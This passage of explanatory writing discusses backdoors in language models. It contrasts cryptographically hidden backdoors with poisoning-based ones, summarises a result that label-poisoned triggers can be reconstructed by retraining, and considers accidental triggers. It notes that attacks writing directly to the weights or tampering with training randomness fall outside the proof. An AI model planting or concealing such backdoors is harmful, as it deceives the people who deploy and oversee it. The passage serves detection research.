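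The theorem shows that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor, but it provides little evidence about triggers that arise by accident in ordinary training. An accidental trigger has no secret key, and nobody designed it to resist inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, an investigator with the same number of labeled examples can learn which inputs are triggers. The investigator can do this by running the same training that taught the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The proof does not cover attackers who write directly to the weights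 or tamper with the randomness of training.

Accidental triggers are not quite the case Kaneko analyzed, because nobody labels the examples with a hidden rule in mind. But the model also learns them from data, so the same reasoning suggests that no cryptographic barrier protects them. The practical barrier is that the investigator needs examples of the trigger, which Kaneko's proof assumes are already available. These examples come from deliberate attacks on the model or from incidents. Before the first incident, an investigator may have none. Afterwards, the investigator has at least one bad context to rerun and vary until the cause becomes clear.
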